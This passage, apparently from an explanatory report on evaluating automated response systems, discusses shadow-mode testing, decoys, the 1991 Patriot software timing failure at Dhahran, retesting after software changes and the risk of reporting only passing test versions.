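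Air defence could benefit even more, because navies seldom publish crews' correct decisions to hold fire. If ships recorded what their automatic mode would have fired on during ordinary patrols, navies could compare those decisions with the crews' on the same tracks.

Investigators have to establish what really happened in each event, including those the system ignored. If they visit only the places where a drone would have dropped water, they will count its false alarms but not the fires it missed. Satellite images and fire service records can reveal some of those fires. Real threats may also be so rare that months of observation yield only a handful, so shadow mode usually needs staged fires as well.

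Shadow mode also provides poor evidence about decoys. An adversary gains little by baiting a system that does not use up water or interceptors, and may save its best decoys until the system can act. Engineers also can't learn from the records what the action would have changed. If a relay had tripped a healthy line, for example, the next line might have overloaded, which engineers can study only in a simulator.

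### Retesting after software changes

A test result applies only to the software version tested. On 25 February 1991, a Patriot battery at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia failed to engage an Iraqi Scud that killed 28 American soldiers. A rounding error in the software's time calculation grew the longer the battery ran. After eight hours, the error shifted the area the radar searched for a missile by about 55 metres. This battery had been running for about 100 hours, and the shift had reached 687 metres.

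American government auditors reported in 1992 that the Army had not expected Patriot to run continuously for so long. The computer scientist Robert Skeel explained the same year that an earlier update had made the time calculation more accurate in some parts of the program but not in others, so the errors no longer cancelled out. The update therefore made the fault worse, and a test lasting one working day would probably have missed it.

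The effects of a change are even harder to predict in learned software. Retraining a drone to ignore steam may make it more likely to ignore thin smoke, even though nobody changed anything labelled "smoke". A manufacturer cannot add 100 clean trials of the old version to 200 of the new one and claim 300 unless it can show that the change did not affect the decisions those trials tested.

Repeated testing can mislead if the manufacturer reports only the version that passed. A responder that attacks 5% of decoys has a 21% chance of passing a test that requires it to attack none of 30. If five successive versions all have that 5% error rate and each is tested on 30 new decoys, the chance that at least one passes is about 70%. Testers should therefore publish the results of every test.

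Engineers can rerun thousands of simulated cases on a relay overnight after each update, but those working on missile defence cannot repeat 20 interceptions each time. They can replay recorded radar and infrared data through the new software and examine every decision that changes. They still need some new flights, because an interceptor that turned towards a different object would have recorded different data from then on.
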